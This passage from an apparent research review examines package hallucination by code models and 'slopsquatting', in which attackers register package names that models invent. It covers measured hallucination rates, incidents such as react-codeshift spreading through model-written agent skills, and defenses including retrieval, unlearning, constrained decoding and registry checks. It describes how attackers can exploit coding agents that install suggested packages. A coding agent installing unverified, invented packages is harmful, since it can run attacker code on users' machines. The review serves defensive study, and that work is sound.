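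Krishna and colleagues also found that larger models tended to do better. They tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust, and the share of answers that named a nonexistent package ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%. Each model answered 455 prompts per language, so the lowest rate is a single bad answer. Models with higher scores on HumanEval, a standard coding test, tended to invent fewer packages, with a strong correlation of −0.79. Models built for coding had higher average rates than general ones, but with so few models the researchers concluded there was probably no real difference.

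Their rates are hard to compare with anyone else's. They used only 13 tasks, several of them about obscure or outdated technology, and some prompts deliberately asked for things that do not exist. They also counted a real package as hallucinated if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, because the model could not have learned about it.

The wording of a request affects the hallucination rate at least as much as the choice of model. Models hallucinated almost twice as often when Krishna and colleagues asked for packages that do not exist. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names in the prompts, rates rose by up to 45 percentage points and reached 81 to 95% in Ruby. A user can include a nonexistent name by accident, for example by misremembering a package or copying a wrong name from a forum.

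Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 300 prompts, from routine jobs to bait, and used a detector to flag suspicious packages. Even after a retry, the model named a flagged package on 0 to 10% of routine prompts and 40 to 73% of bait prompts. They passed the prompts it failed to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which failed on 71 of those 85 prompts.

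Raj and Sahu also report that 90 of the 179 flagged references were to names already on PyPI, which they describe as squats or low-quality lookalikes. However, 36 of those 90 were to `pil`, and correct code for Pillow contains `import PIL`. Several other names on their list are also the import names of real packages, such as `skimage` for `scikit-image`. Much of this finding may come from the same mistake that Churilov had to correct.

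### Why Rust is different

The highest recent rates for leading models come from Rust, whose packages are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave six models 2,794 tasks each and collected 16,764 pieces of code. Of the 48,494 crate references in that code, 22.23% were to crates that did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate at 16.18%, more than three times its rate in Churilov's study, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest at 26.90%.

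About 45% of the hallucinated references were to real parts of Rust, mostly modules in its standard library. A model might use the standard `thread` module without importing it, so the code appears to refer to a separate crate called `thread`. The program fails to compile, but the model has not made up a package. Without these cases, the hallucination rate would be about 12%.

Rust is also less exposed to slopsquatting through source code. Its package manager, Cargo, downloads a crate only if the project's dependency file lists it, so a wrong name in the code fetches nothing. The risk arises when a developer or coding agent sees the resulting error and adds the missing crate to that file. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the references they counted as an early sign of trouble, not as attempted installs.

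Unlike in other languages, neither a model's size nor its temperature significantly affected the rate in Rust. The invented names were also closer to real ones. Excluding the misused modules, 86% of hallucinated references were within five edits of an existing crate, compared with 51% of invented names in the 2024 Python data. Part of that difference arises because the Rust figure counts a name every time it appears, which gives common mistakes more weight, while the Python figure counts each name once. Missing hyphens explained about a third of the Rust cases.

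### Models that can look things up

Coding agents can search the web, query a registry or try installing a package. Churilov did not test agents, but notes that such lookups could eliminate hallucinations. The rates so far are therefore for models working from memory, and an agent that checks names first should have a lower rate.

The security company Trend Micro tested coding agents that reason step by step and search the web (Park, *Slopsquatting*). TrendAI's article on the same work, also titled *Slopsquatting*, shows Anthropic's Claude Code starting a web search by itself to validate a package. It also describes OpenAI's Codex CLI running tests and using failed imports to drop libraries that do not exist.

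Failed imports are a weak safeguard against an attacker, because the errors stop as soon as somebody registers the invented name. A web search is a better safeguard if it leads to the real project's documentation, but a worse one if it finds only the attacker's page.

Rubino's *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting* tested ten models with and without a registry lookup, using 30 package names from 16 registries that models were already known to invent. Without the lookup, the share of names accepted ranged from 0 to 87% across the models. With it, no model exceeded 3%, and only 2 of 299 attempts failed. The test was small, and Rubino ran it to promote the lookup tool. Because the names were chosen to cause trouble, the results show that a lookup can stop a known invention, but not how often agents invent packages in everyday work.

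### Where the names come from

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models settle on particular names. Spracklen and colleagues found almost no support for one of them, that models learned the names from packages that have since been deleted. They had expected deletions to matter, but only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names, or 0.17%, belonged to packages deleted from PyPI.

Confusion between languages also explains some of the invented names. In the same data, 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages, while eight other registries together accounted for less than 1%. Zheng and colleagues traced 38.9% of the most frequent invented Rust crates, again leaving out misused modules, to other languages or to systems such as Windows.

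Churilov suggests that shared training data explains why five models from four companies invent the same names. The companies collect much of the same public text, so a tutorial that calls a package by its module name or a nickname will lead all of their models to the same wrong name. The Rust results fit this idea. The models' invented names overlapped far more for misused standard modules, which appear throughout Rust code, than for other invented crates (0.44 versus 0.16 on average). But nobody outside these companies can check the training data, and Churilov could not tell whether the high overlap between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini came from shared data or from similar habits.

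Those habits are Churilov's other explanation. If many real packages follow a pattern, a model may extend the pattern to a package that does not exist. `@ember/service` shows how hard it is to separate this from the effect of shared data. The name looks like an ordinary scoped npm package, so a model could reach it by following the convention, but it also appears in a great deal of correct Ember code. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, but it affects how a company would fix its model. Correcting individual names might be enough if the cause is shared data, while fixing a naming habit would require changing how the model forms names in general.

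A model might also join the beginning of one real name to the end of another. This would explain why so many invented Python names sound right but are far from any single real package. Edit distance cannot confirm this, because both blends and names made up from nothing score as far from any real name. Zheng and colleagues looked at beginnings and endings, but only for crates within three edits of a real one, where most of the name matches anyway. Measuring how common such blends are would require comparing the parts of each invented name with the parts of real ones.

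## Have attackers used the invented names?

In a "slopsquatting" attack, a model invents a package name that is not in the registry, and an attacker who has discovered or guessed the name registers it and publishes malicious code under it. The next time the model suggests the name, a developer or coding agent that trusts the suggestion installs the attacker's code instead of getting an error. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting," and Andrew Nesbitt popularized it on Mastodon.

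Models are known to invent package names and repeat them. To confirm an attack, an investigator would also have to show that someone published a malicious package under a name models were already inventing, that somebody installed it on a model's advice, and that it did damage. Security companies and news sites have described several incidents as attacks of this kind, but none of their reports contains evidence for every step.

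### Two harmless tests

In 2023 Bar Lanyado noticed models recommending a nonexistent Python package, `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a command with that name, but developers get it by installing a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under the invented name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. The wrong name also appeared in the README, or introductory file, of a research project from the Chinese company Alibaba.

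This showed that an invented name can attract a lot of traffic. It is less clear how much of it came from models. A developer who sees the command `huggingface-cli` in a tutorial could easily assume the package has the same name, much as people kept requesting `cucumber-js` from npm. Either a person or a model could have made the mistake in Alibaba's README.

The second test has a clearer link to a model. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the npm name `react-codeshift` to a single commit on October 17, 2025, which added 47 model-written skills to a public GitHub project, apparently without review. Skills are instruction files that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of work. At least two of the 47 contained instructions to update old code with `react-codeshift`, which did not exist. The name combines parts of the names of two real tools,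 `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

Other developers then copied the project, including the mistake. When Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories. About 100 of them were copies that still had the file in its original place, one user had put it in more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. None was a major project. Since all 237 go back to one commit, they show how quickly a bad instruction can spread, but they say nothing about how often models invent this name. (DZone, a site for software developers, has the order reversed and describes the name as spreading after its registration.)

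The skills used npx, a tool that comes with npm and runs a program from a package, downloading the package first if necessary. npx asks for confirmation before downloading, but Eriksen expects agents and most people to agree automatically.

### What a download count can show

Scanners and mirrors usually download a new npm package 60 to 100 times on its first day. After that, according to Eriksen, a package that nobody uses gets no downloads. `react-codeshift` had about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes those 12 later downloads to agents following the skills.

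That is the likeliest explanation, because the name appeared mainly in files written for agents. But a download count shows only that a computer fetched the file, not whether the code ran. Each download could have come from an agent, a developer who pasted in the command, or another researcher who had noticed the same name. A few curious people could account for all 12 downloads.

Download counts can also be too low. Before January 14, every attempt to install `react-codeshift` failed, and failed attempts do not appear in npm's figures. A company that keeps its own copies of public packages may download a package once and install it on hundreds of machines.

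`huggingface-cli` averaged about 330 downloads a day. Eriksen's baseline comes from npm and may not hold exactly for PyPI, but scanners are unlikely to explain a number that large. Somebody was requesting the package, and an attacker in Lanyado's place could have reached many computers. However, the download count doesn't show how many people got the name from a model and how many guessed it themselves.

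### `unused-imports`

The best-known malicious example is `unused-imports`, an npm package whose name resembles that of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a real add-on for the code checker ESLint. It was one of 126 packages in a campaign that Koi Security (2025) discovered in October 2025 and named PhantomRaven. Together, the packages had more than 86,000 downloads. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malware, advises treating any computer that installed the package as fully compromised.

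Koi Security claims that the attacker chose the names to exploit hallucinations. It argues that they are close enough to real names for a model to suggest them, too different to be typing errors, and plausible enough that developers will not question them. But a name could have all these traits without a model ever having produced it, and Koi's report includes no model output containing one of the names. Aikido is more cautious, calling `unused-imports` "potentially an intentional slopsquatting attack."

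ESLint's naming conventions are another possible explanation. Its configuration files have traditionally left out the prefix `eslint-plugin-`, so a developer who uses the real add-on correctly may write just `unused-imports` in a project's settings. Many other PhantomRaven names refer to add-ons for Babel, a JavaScript conversion tool whose settings allow the same kind of shortening. Anyone who installs a package by the shortened name in such a file will get the wrong one, even if no model is involved.

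Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, examined 88 later packages from the same campaign and also called the strategy slopsquatting, but they use the word for registering any plausible unclaimed name. They say some of the names relied on developers forgetting a scope, a human error that Neupane and colleagues had already found in older attacks.

A model could make the same mistake because its training text contains many of those configuration files. Both people and models may therefore get the name `unused-imports` wrong. The available evidence includes neither a dated answer in which a model recommended the name before the attacker registered it nor any sign that the attacker was thinking of models.

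Other packages in the campaign suggest different motives. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 packages to the original count and described the campaign as imitating brands such as Adobe and Airbnb. Misal and Raj found names copied from a company's private packages, as in dependency confusion. The malicious version of `unused-imports` was numbered 9.9.0, and another package reached 99.0.0. Such high version numbers are typical of dependency confusion and don't make a model more likely to recommend a package.

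In March 2026 the packages' author contacted Endor Labs, the company that had published Misal and Raj's report, and denied any malicious intent. The author said the aim was to show organizations that their build systems were vulnerable, and perhaps to collect bug bounties. Koi Security's list of the publishing accounts includes one with the name of the bounty platform HackerOne in it, which fits this explanation.

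The reports disagree about what the packages took. Koi Security says they were stealing access tokens. Misal and Raj say no secrets or credentials appear to have left the affected machines, though the packages collected email addresses and details of computers and build systems. Misal and Raj also point out that nothing in the packages identified them as research and that the packages' author used more than 50 disposable accounts. Even if the author's account is true, the packages took data from people who had not agreed to a test, which counts as harm, as it did with torchtriton. New packages kept appearing after that exchange, as late as April 26, 2026.

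The number of people PhantomRaven affected is unclear. Sonatype treats the 86,000 downloads as potential victims, but many were probably automatic. The 126 packages averaged about 680 downloads each, several times the usual first-day traffic for one release, but some packages had several releases, and scanners may download each of them. Koi Security reports finding other software that depended on PhantomRaven packages, which is better evidence that somebody used them. Koi also says developers chose these dependencies on a model's advice, but does not explain how it knows.

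npm has since replaced `unused-imports` with a harmless placeholder. The placeholder was still getting 233 downloads a week in February 2026, according to DZone, which suggests that either AI tools still recommend the name or some projects still list it in their lockfiles. Developers who leave off the prefix are a third possibility.

### The August 2026 campaign on npm

In early August 2026, somebody published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The packages installed software that let the attacker control the victim's computer remotely. The first report, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, called the attack slopsquatting in its headline, but its text said only that the names appeared to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) quoted that description. By August 8, Loupia (2026) had stated as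 fact, in the headline *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, that nearly 800 malicious packages were exploiting AI hallucinations.

Other companies that tracked the campaign did not mention hallucinations. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) noted that the attacker seemed to be automating part of the work, combining recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) counted 789 packages, and Sonatype counted 846.

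The security company CloudSEK (2026) found 993 packages and determined that their names were copied from the internal package names of T-Bank, a Russian financial group formerly called Tinkoff. The term "bnpl" stands for "buy now, pay later," one of the bank's products. In a strict comparison of how the names begin, 850 matched T-Bank's naming, and most of the rest were general banking terms that could have come from the same source. Only seven pointed to a different source.

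The attacker could have guessed some of these names from software that T-Bank publishes. Others contained the paths of internal services, such as `sme.rko.conversionpayments.web`, which CloudSEK considers too specific to invent. The attacker must have had a real list of the bank's systems, perhaps from a leaked lockfile or a former employee. The malware also checked whether it was running inside T-Bank's network.

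OpenSourceMalware had also found the bank's web addresses in the malware, but could not tell whether they were targets or decoys. It suspected a link to Moika, an earlier campaign that published more than 250 packages on npm in the spring of 2026. The Hacker News describes Moika as dependency confusion, which supports CloudSEK's reading of the later campaign.

The evidence for dependency confusion is much stronger than the evidence for slopsquatting. The bank's private package names look like nonsense to a reader who does not know its systems, so they are easy to mistake for names a model hallucinated. A company that believed the headlines might start checking its models' suggestions, when the actual weakness was in how its package managers choose between registries.

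CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack succeeded against T-Bank or anyone else. npm 12's block on install scripts would not have reliably protected anyone who installed one of the packages, because many of the packages, including the first OpenSourceMalware analyzed, ran their code when a program imported them.

### Other attacks that involve models

The PromptMink campaign is sometimes listed alongside these cases. The security company ReversingLabs attributes it to Famous Chollima, a North Korean hacking group. According to DZone, the attackers published their own packages and made them attractive to models, rather than registering hallucinated names. A model that picks one of these packages has misjudged a real package, not hallucinated one. Checking that the package exists will therefore not catch the mistake, and different safeguards are needed.

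In July 2026, researchers demonstrated an attack called HalluSquatting, in which hallucinations by popular AI assistants led to an attacker's code running on a user's computer (Kovacs, 2026, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*). The demonstration is further evidence that such attacks are possible, but it does not show that criminals have used them.

The nearest thing to a victim's account comes from the software company Softjourn. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, August 2026) reports that a coding agent there recommended a package whose name it had invented and an attacker had already registered. Softjourn requires its engineers to check such recommendations by hand. The engineer found a GitHub project that was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install the package. If the account is accurate, every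 step of the attack happened except the installation and the damage. However, the account is second-hand, and a new project with few downloads could also be legitimate.

### Does anyone register the names models invent?

In all the malicious cases so far, investigators started with a package and then asked whether a model had invented its name. Churilov instead started with the 2,282 names that his five models had invented in April 2026 and checked which had been registered by November 7.

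Churilov found that 25 of the invented names, or 1.1%, had been registered. One package had contained malware, which npm had removed. Another was empty, and its publisher described it as a reservation. A third was also empty. Churilov did not inspect the files in the remaining 22, so they may include more malware, or they may all be ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose the same names. He does not infer anyone's motives from the registrations, because researchers and defenders also reserve names.

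Developers start so many new projects that they were bound to use a few of the invented names by coincidence. The study had no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had invented, so the 1.1% cannot show whether a name becomes more likely to be registered because models invent it.

An accident provided some evidence on whether publishing a list of invented names leads people to register them. On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket. The next day he mistakenly put it in a public repository, where it remained until November 7. Some of the names had also appeared in early versions of his paper. He had never published the names that only some of the models invented, so he could compare the two groups.

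Churilov wrote down his plan for the comparison before checking any registry. The main comparison group was the names that exactly four of the five models had invented, since these were most like the published ones. He then kept only names that had counterparts of similar length and frequency in the other group.

| Group | Names | Registered by November 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Published, main comparison | 87 | 0 |
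| Unpublished, main comparison | 101 | 2 (2.0%) |
| All published names | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| All unpublished names | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |

The difference in the main comparison could easily be chance (p = 0.50). The 95% confidence interval runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower for published names to one 2.5 points higher. If the normal rate is about 1%, this result is consistent with publication tripling it. Churilov calculated that the study was large enough to detect an effect reliably only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

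The zero is only weakly reassuring, for two more reasons. First, few people may have seen the list. An archived copy had 20 downloads, and one outsider made a public copy of the repository, which is still online. Second, outsiders could not have registered some of the published names, such as the four under Ember's scope, which lowers the published group's rate regardless of what attackers intend. The comparison group probably contains some such names too, but nobody has counted them.

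Only one published name was registered. Churilov had printed it in the second version of his paper, and 47 days later someone registered it and uploaded an archive with no code. Among the unpublished names, half of the registrations came within 89 days, and the fastest took 13 days.

Churilov also found that the models still suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before his tests. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced them all with placeholders, so installing one should now be harmless. The other ten were on PyPI, which had removed the packages. Two more npm names with malware records belonged to packages that are no longer published.

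He regards such names as natural targets for slopsquatting, since models keep suggesting them after the malware is gone. That is a good reason for registries to keep the names blocked, but it does not show that the original attackers chose them because of models. Ordinary typosquatters choose names that people are likely to use by mistake, and a model trained on those people's writing may repeat their mistakes.

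### How much harm is confirmed

| Case | Did a model invent the name first? | Was the package malicious? | Did a model lead anyone to install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes | No | Probably, but the share is unknown |
| `react-codeshift` | Yes | No | Probably, through copied skills |
| `unused-imports` | Unknown | Yes, though its author denies bad intent | Claimed, without published evidence |
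| August 2026 campaign | Almost certainly not | Yes | No evidence |
| One npm name in Churilov's data | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

No public case has a well-supported yes in all three columns, so as of early December 2026 there is no confirmed harm from slopsquatting. However, malicious packages that reports labeled as slopsquatting did collect data from real computers.

In the last case in the table, models invented the name in April and somebody published malware under it within about six months, though no victim has come forward. The attacker may have chosen the name deliberately, or may have hit it by luck, since campaigns now publish hundreds of packages at a time.

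Harm from invented names could easily go unnoticed. Once an attacker registers a name, the package exists, and a model that recommends it no longer appears to be inventing anything. To show that the name was invented, an investigator would need a model's answer from before the registration, and developers rarely have a reason to keep one. The commit that adds the package carries the developer's name, so it may not show that a model suggested the package. If the registry later deletes the package, investigators may be unable to establish even its age. Churilov could not find creation dates for malicious packages that PyPI had removed.

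Victims may also never learn that a model invented the package name. Someone who traces stolen credentials to a malicious package may assume that a colleague mistyped the name of a real one. Companies that do work out what happened have little reason to publish it.

Still, the lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that successful attacks have been rare. Many coding agents keep session logs, which could show a model naming a package and then installing it. Security companies would gain publicity from the first proven case, and some have been quick to use the label on much weaker evidence. Attackers also have alternatives that do not depend on a model's output. The group behind the August campaign did not need a model to invent package names because it already had a list of its target's.

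## Which checks stop a wrong package before it is installed?

Defenders can stop a wrong package when a model writes its name, when a tool looks up the name, when somebody registers the name, or when a package manager installs the package. Most published experiments study the names that models write, because invented names are easy to count at that stage. There is less evidence on the later checks, even though they matter most once an attacker has registered a name.

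### Better prompts and safer token choices

The simplest defenses don't change the model's weights. In retrieval, a search tool finds real packages related to the request and adds them to the prompt. In self-refinement, the model checks its own answer and tries again if it finds a mistake. Spracklen and colleagues tested both, with modest results. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that in their tests, retrieval lowered DeepSeek-Coder's mention-level rate from 16.14% to 12.24%, and self-refinement lowered CodeLlama's only from 26.28% to 25.51%.

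Djire and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with seven defenses, eight small open models and four languages. Two of the defenses were retrieval and self-refinement, and the other five changed how a model picks its tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Nudging uses a second model whenever the main one has low confidence. DoLa compares the scores from early and late layers of the network and favors tokens whose scores rise in the late layers.

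With no defense, the models' average mention-level rate was 29.7%. Retrieval lowered it the most, to 18.1%. Greedy decoding and self-refinement both lowered it to 25.6%, while DoLa raised it to 38.0%. Retrieval also had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language, according to the paper's detailed results (the figure in the abstract is 18).

Retrieval reduced the rate of invented packages on average, but in JavaScript the rate rose from 23.4% to 36.1%, and seven of the eight models got worse. In the other three languages combined, it fell from 31.8% to 12.1%. The researchers suspect that their npm index or search settings caused the increase, so a better index might fix the problem. Even so, a team that turned on retrieval without testing it in its own language could end up with more invented packages.

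These figures correct for the mistake of counting Python's standard modules as invented packages. In Python, that mistake added 9.4 percentage points to the rate for self-refinement but only 2.8 to the rate for retrieval. Before the correction, greedy decoding looked slightly better than self-refinement (27.4% against 28.4%), but afterward the two were about level (19.3% and 19.0%).

Prompts that asked for made-up packages were much harder to defend against. Retrieval or self-refinement did best in 29 of the 32 combinations, and retrieval cut one model's Python rate from 77.2% to 11.4%. But no defense brought any model's rate below 55% in Ruby.

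The researchers used retrieval only when models listed packages, not when the models wrote code, so its effect on code is unknown. In Liu and colleagues' tests, retrieval also increased the average response time by 10 to 70%, depending on the model, and self-refinement increased it by 5 to 94%.

### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, in this case answers without invented packages. Spracklen and colleagues report that it cut the rate of invented packages by more than 80% in DeepSeek-Coder and by 61% in CodeLlama. Both models then wrote much worse code, as measured by the HumanEval test.

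| Method and model | Mention-level rate | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.14% → 2.66% | 72.6% → 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning, CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% → 10.27% | 18.3% → 4.3% |
| Adaptive unlearning, DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.23% → 2.56% | 67.0% → 68.6% |
| Adaptive unlearning, DeepSeek-Coder 16B | 27.75% → 6.13% | 77.4% → 73.2% |

The last two rows come from *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to get the benefit of fine-tuning without the damage. Their coding score averages four tests, so it is not comparable with the HumanEval scores above it. In the paper's method, adaptive unlearning, the model answers coding prompts, and a program checks the packages it names against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping all other text close to what the model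 would have written anyway. That constraint proved essential, because the model's coding ability deteriorated badly in an early version without it.

The model repeats this loop many times. Once a prompt stops producing invented packages, or after five rounds, the model rephrases it so that the training doesn't apply only to one exact wording. With six rounds of rephrasing, the rate of invented packages on test prompts was 3.9%, compared with 12.7% when the team trained on the original prompts alone.

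The researchers, though, trained on only 20 prompts, chosen because they triggered many invented names, and tested on 40 prompts, two rewordings of each original. The results therefore show that the improvement survives rephrasing, but not that it extends to new tasks. The training also lowered the larger model's coding score. A simpler method, which only trains against the invented names, barely changed that score but left the model's hallucination rate at 13.75%.

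*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents BOUND, a method that finds the five weight matrices that most affect whether a model is more likely to produce an invented package name than a real one, and trains small corrections to those alone. This takes less than two minutes and produces a file of about 731 kilobytes. The researchers edited three open models, using 50 prompts at a time, then tested them on hundreds of other prompts that had led to invented names in most attempts. The average mention-level hallucination rate fell from 44.2% to 15.3%, with little change in HumanEval scores.

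The benefit was smaller when the models did tasks other than recommending packages. The rate fell by 34.0% when they wrote pip install commands and by only 12.8% when they wrote code. Coding agents mostly write code and run commands, so a method that works well on package lists may help them much less.

BOUND's comparison methods also show that a low hallucination rate can be misleading. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts, Llama 3.1 included no packages in its install commands, whether invented or real. Any test of a defense therefore needs to count the valid packages that remain.

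### Allowing only listed names

PackMonitor, from Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, stops a model from finishing a package name that is not on a list, rather than trying to make the model better at judging names. If the list contained only `requests`, `requests-oauthlib` and `rich`, the model could not finish any other package name.

1. PackMonitor turns the list into a map of permitted character sequences, called a deterministic finite automaton. Every name has to start with `r`, and after `re` the only way forward leads to `requests`.
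2. While the model writes, a parser follows the text. It does nothing until it finds `pip install` inside a code block.
3. From then on, PackMonitor works out which tokens would keep the name on a permitted path. A token often contains several characters, so it checks them all.
4. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so those tokens get a probability of exactly zero. It then chooses among the remaining tokens as usual.
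5. PackMonitor permits a space or line break only after a complete name. Having written `requests`, the model can stop there or continue with `-oauthlib`, but it cannot add anything else.

The real list held 706,618 PyPI names. Building the map took 4.4 seconds, which is too slow to repeat for every request, so PackMonitor saves it and reloads it in less than a tenth of a second. With PackMonitor, responses from five open models took 7 to 28% longer, and the models' mention-level rates fell from between 3.25% and 8.39% to zero. HumanEval scores did not change, but HumanEval asks for short functions, so the monitor probably never switched on.

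PackMonitor's result of zero invented names follows from its design, which forces a model that is about to invent a name to write a different one. The tests did not check whether the replacement package suited the task. CodeLlama named 1,514 packages with PackMonitor and 1,004 without it, so the monitor seems to have done more than replace invented names with real ones.

A list of everything on PyPI includes whatever attackers have registered there. A company can avoid this by giving PackMonitor its own list of approved packages. The company would need control over how the model picks tokens, which is possible with a model on its own servers but usually not with one it reaches over the internet. So far, PackMonitor covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers. The researchers have not tested it on dependency files, container build instructions, or coding agents.

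### Looking the name up

Looking up package names in the registry after the model has answered works with any model, and Rubino's small test suggests that it catches nearly all known invented names that are still unregistered. But these are the least dangerous cases, since installing an unregistered name fails anyway. Once an attacker registers the name, it passes the lookup, which Spracklen and colleagues call the "illusion of verification." They add that an attacker can supply a convincing README, documentation and a GitHub project, which may fool even a careful developer.

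An early lookup is still worth doing because it keeps invented names out of files that people and agents will use later. Checking the skills that spread `react-codeshift` would have kept the name out of 237 repositories while anyone could still register it.

Raj and Sahu built a detector that first looks up each package on PyPI. If the name is missing, the detector checks a table of 24 import names that differ from their package names, such as `cv2` for `opencv-python`, and flags the name if it finds no match. If the name exists, a classifier examines ten features of the package, including the length of its name, its maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. When the detector flags a package, the model tries again, and after a second failure the request goes to a larger model.

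The researchers tested 300 prompts, 105 of which they wrote to provoke invented packages. On the first try, 186 prompts produced code with no flagged packages. The retry fixed another 28 and the larger model 14, for a total of 228 (76%). In the other 72 cases, the user would get a warning not to install the package.

Half of the flagged references were to names already on PyPI, which a simple lookup would have passed. The researchers take this as proof that the second layer is necessary. However, its warnings include many false alarms, partly because the detector checks its table of import names only when a name is missing from PyPI. This rule is meant to stop attackers from using a table entry to avoid detection. But `pil` exists on PyPI, so the detector doesn't check the table even when the code correctly imports Pillow.

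Two of the classifier's ten features, the number of maintainers and the GitHub link, provided 82% of its signal. A handwritten rule that flagged only packages lacking both scored 0.99 on average, compared with 0.98 for the classifier, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect). A stricter rule that flagged packages lacking either one scored only 0.55 because it also caught real packages, such as those with no GitHub link. All these scores come from test sets with only 2 to 12 invented names each. PyPI's public data often omits maintainers, so small legitimate projects can look suspicious. An attacker can easily add a GitHub link, and the researchers did not test the detector against anyone who tried.

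Because such clues are weak, it makes sense to report how suspicious a package is instead of just passing or failing it. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, attach a probability to each warning. A name missing from PyPI starts at 0.98. A package that is less than 180 days old and lists no author starts at 0.30, as if three of ten earlier packages like it had turned out to be bad. Each verdict from a human reviewer then updates the figure:

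probability = (3 + confirmed cases) / (10 + confirmed cases + false alarms)

The researchers estimated the starting value of 0.30 rather than measuring it. One false alarm lowers it to 0.27, and twenty lower it to 0.10. A company could, for example, block packages above 0.90 and send any others above 0.20 to a reviewer.

Hillah and colleagues tested the detector on answers from six models. The 1,134 answers to realistic coding tasks contained no invented packages, after allowing for import names such as `cv2`. In another 600 answers, to prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, the age and author checks raised ten warnings that a plain lookup would not have raised. All ten concerned two registered packages that the prompts had asked for by name, and they do not claim that either package is malicious. The test therefore shows that the detector can pick out young packages with sparse records,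 but not that it can find attacks.

### At the registry

A registry that refuses a bad package name protects all its users, including developers who have never heard of slopsquatting. According to *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025), registries impose few naming rules beyond restricting characters and banning duplicates. npm and PyPI also compare the spelling of new names with existing ones, but this catches typing errors better than names invented by a model, which are often spelled unlike any real name.

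ConfuGuard, the researchers' own system, compares package names by meaning as well as spelling. It looks for popular packages that a new one might be imitating, then uses information such as the README, the maintainers and the version history to rule out packages that are probably harmless. This lowered the false-positive rate from 77% to 13%. A check takes 6.8 seconds on average. In the system's first three months of use at a partner company, analysts confirmed that 301 of the packages it flagged were real attacks.

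False positives are hard to define because a harmless package may become malicious later. The researchers reviewed 601 packages that earlier work had flagged for their names but that malware scans had not identified as malicious. They judged that 137 of these (22.8%) were probably intended for later attacks. ConfuGuard's definition of an attack covers such packages but excludes names that do not imitate anything. It could therefore exclude a plausible name that a model invented, if the name does not resemble that of any particular package.

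A registry could also ban names that models are known to invent, starting with the few that all five of Churilov's models invented. But the ban list would need updating as models change, and each ban would prevent developers from using a plausible name they might want for a real project.

Deciding whether to block a name is easier when it has already hosted malware, since few honest developers would want it. npm puts a harmless placeholder under many such names, which keeps attackers from reusing them but lets the installation succeed. A lookup will still find the package, and an agent may add it to a project and not discover that it does nothing until the code fails. If npm blocked the name instead, the installation would fail immediately. When PyPI removes a malicious package, someone could register the name again unless the administrators also ban it.

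Registries' own logs are probably the best evidence about which names to reserve. When an install fails because the package does not exist, the registry still receives the requested name, and a name that thousands of computers request is an obvious candidate. Publishing these logs would let researchers measure how often agents request invented packages in everyday work, instead of relying on test prompts. It would also give attackers a list of targets ranked by demand. Some of the names would belong to companies' private packages, which misconfigured computers request from the public registry, so attackers could also use the list for dependency confusion.

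A registry could reserve the most requested unregistered names itself instead of publishing the request data. It would then have to separate names invented by models from typing errors and private package names, but a request log does not show the reason for a request. Sharing the data privately with a few researchers would be less risky than publishing it, but fewer people could check the results.

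### At installation

The experiments on models stop once the model has named a package, so the case for controls at installation rests mainly on how package managers work and how past attacks unfolded.

An approved-package list is the strictest of these controls. A company sets up an internal registry of vetted packages, and its computers install only from that registry. Trying to install an invented package name then causes an error, even if an attacker has registered the name on PyPI. This protection fails if the internal registry forwards requests for unknown names to a public one, and many companies configure theirs to do so for convenience. The main drawback is the work of vetting packages and the time developers spend waiting for it. Spracklen and colleagues recommend the practice but point out that its effectiveness depends on how well the company can detect malware.

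A lockfile can store a hash of each package file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The package manager checks the hash at every later install and stops if it differs. This check does not detect whether the developer chose the wrong package. If an agent adds an attacker's package, the lockfile records that package's hash, and every colleague and build server then installs the same malware. A lockfile does help when a package starts out harmless and a later version is malicious, because the project stays on the recorded version until somebody updates it.

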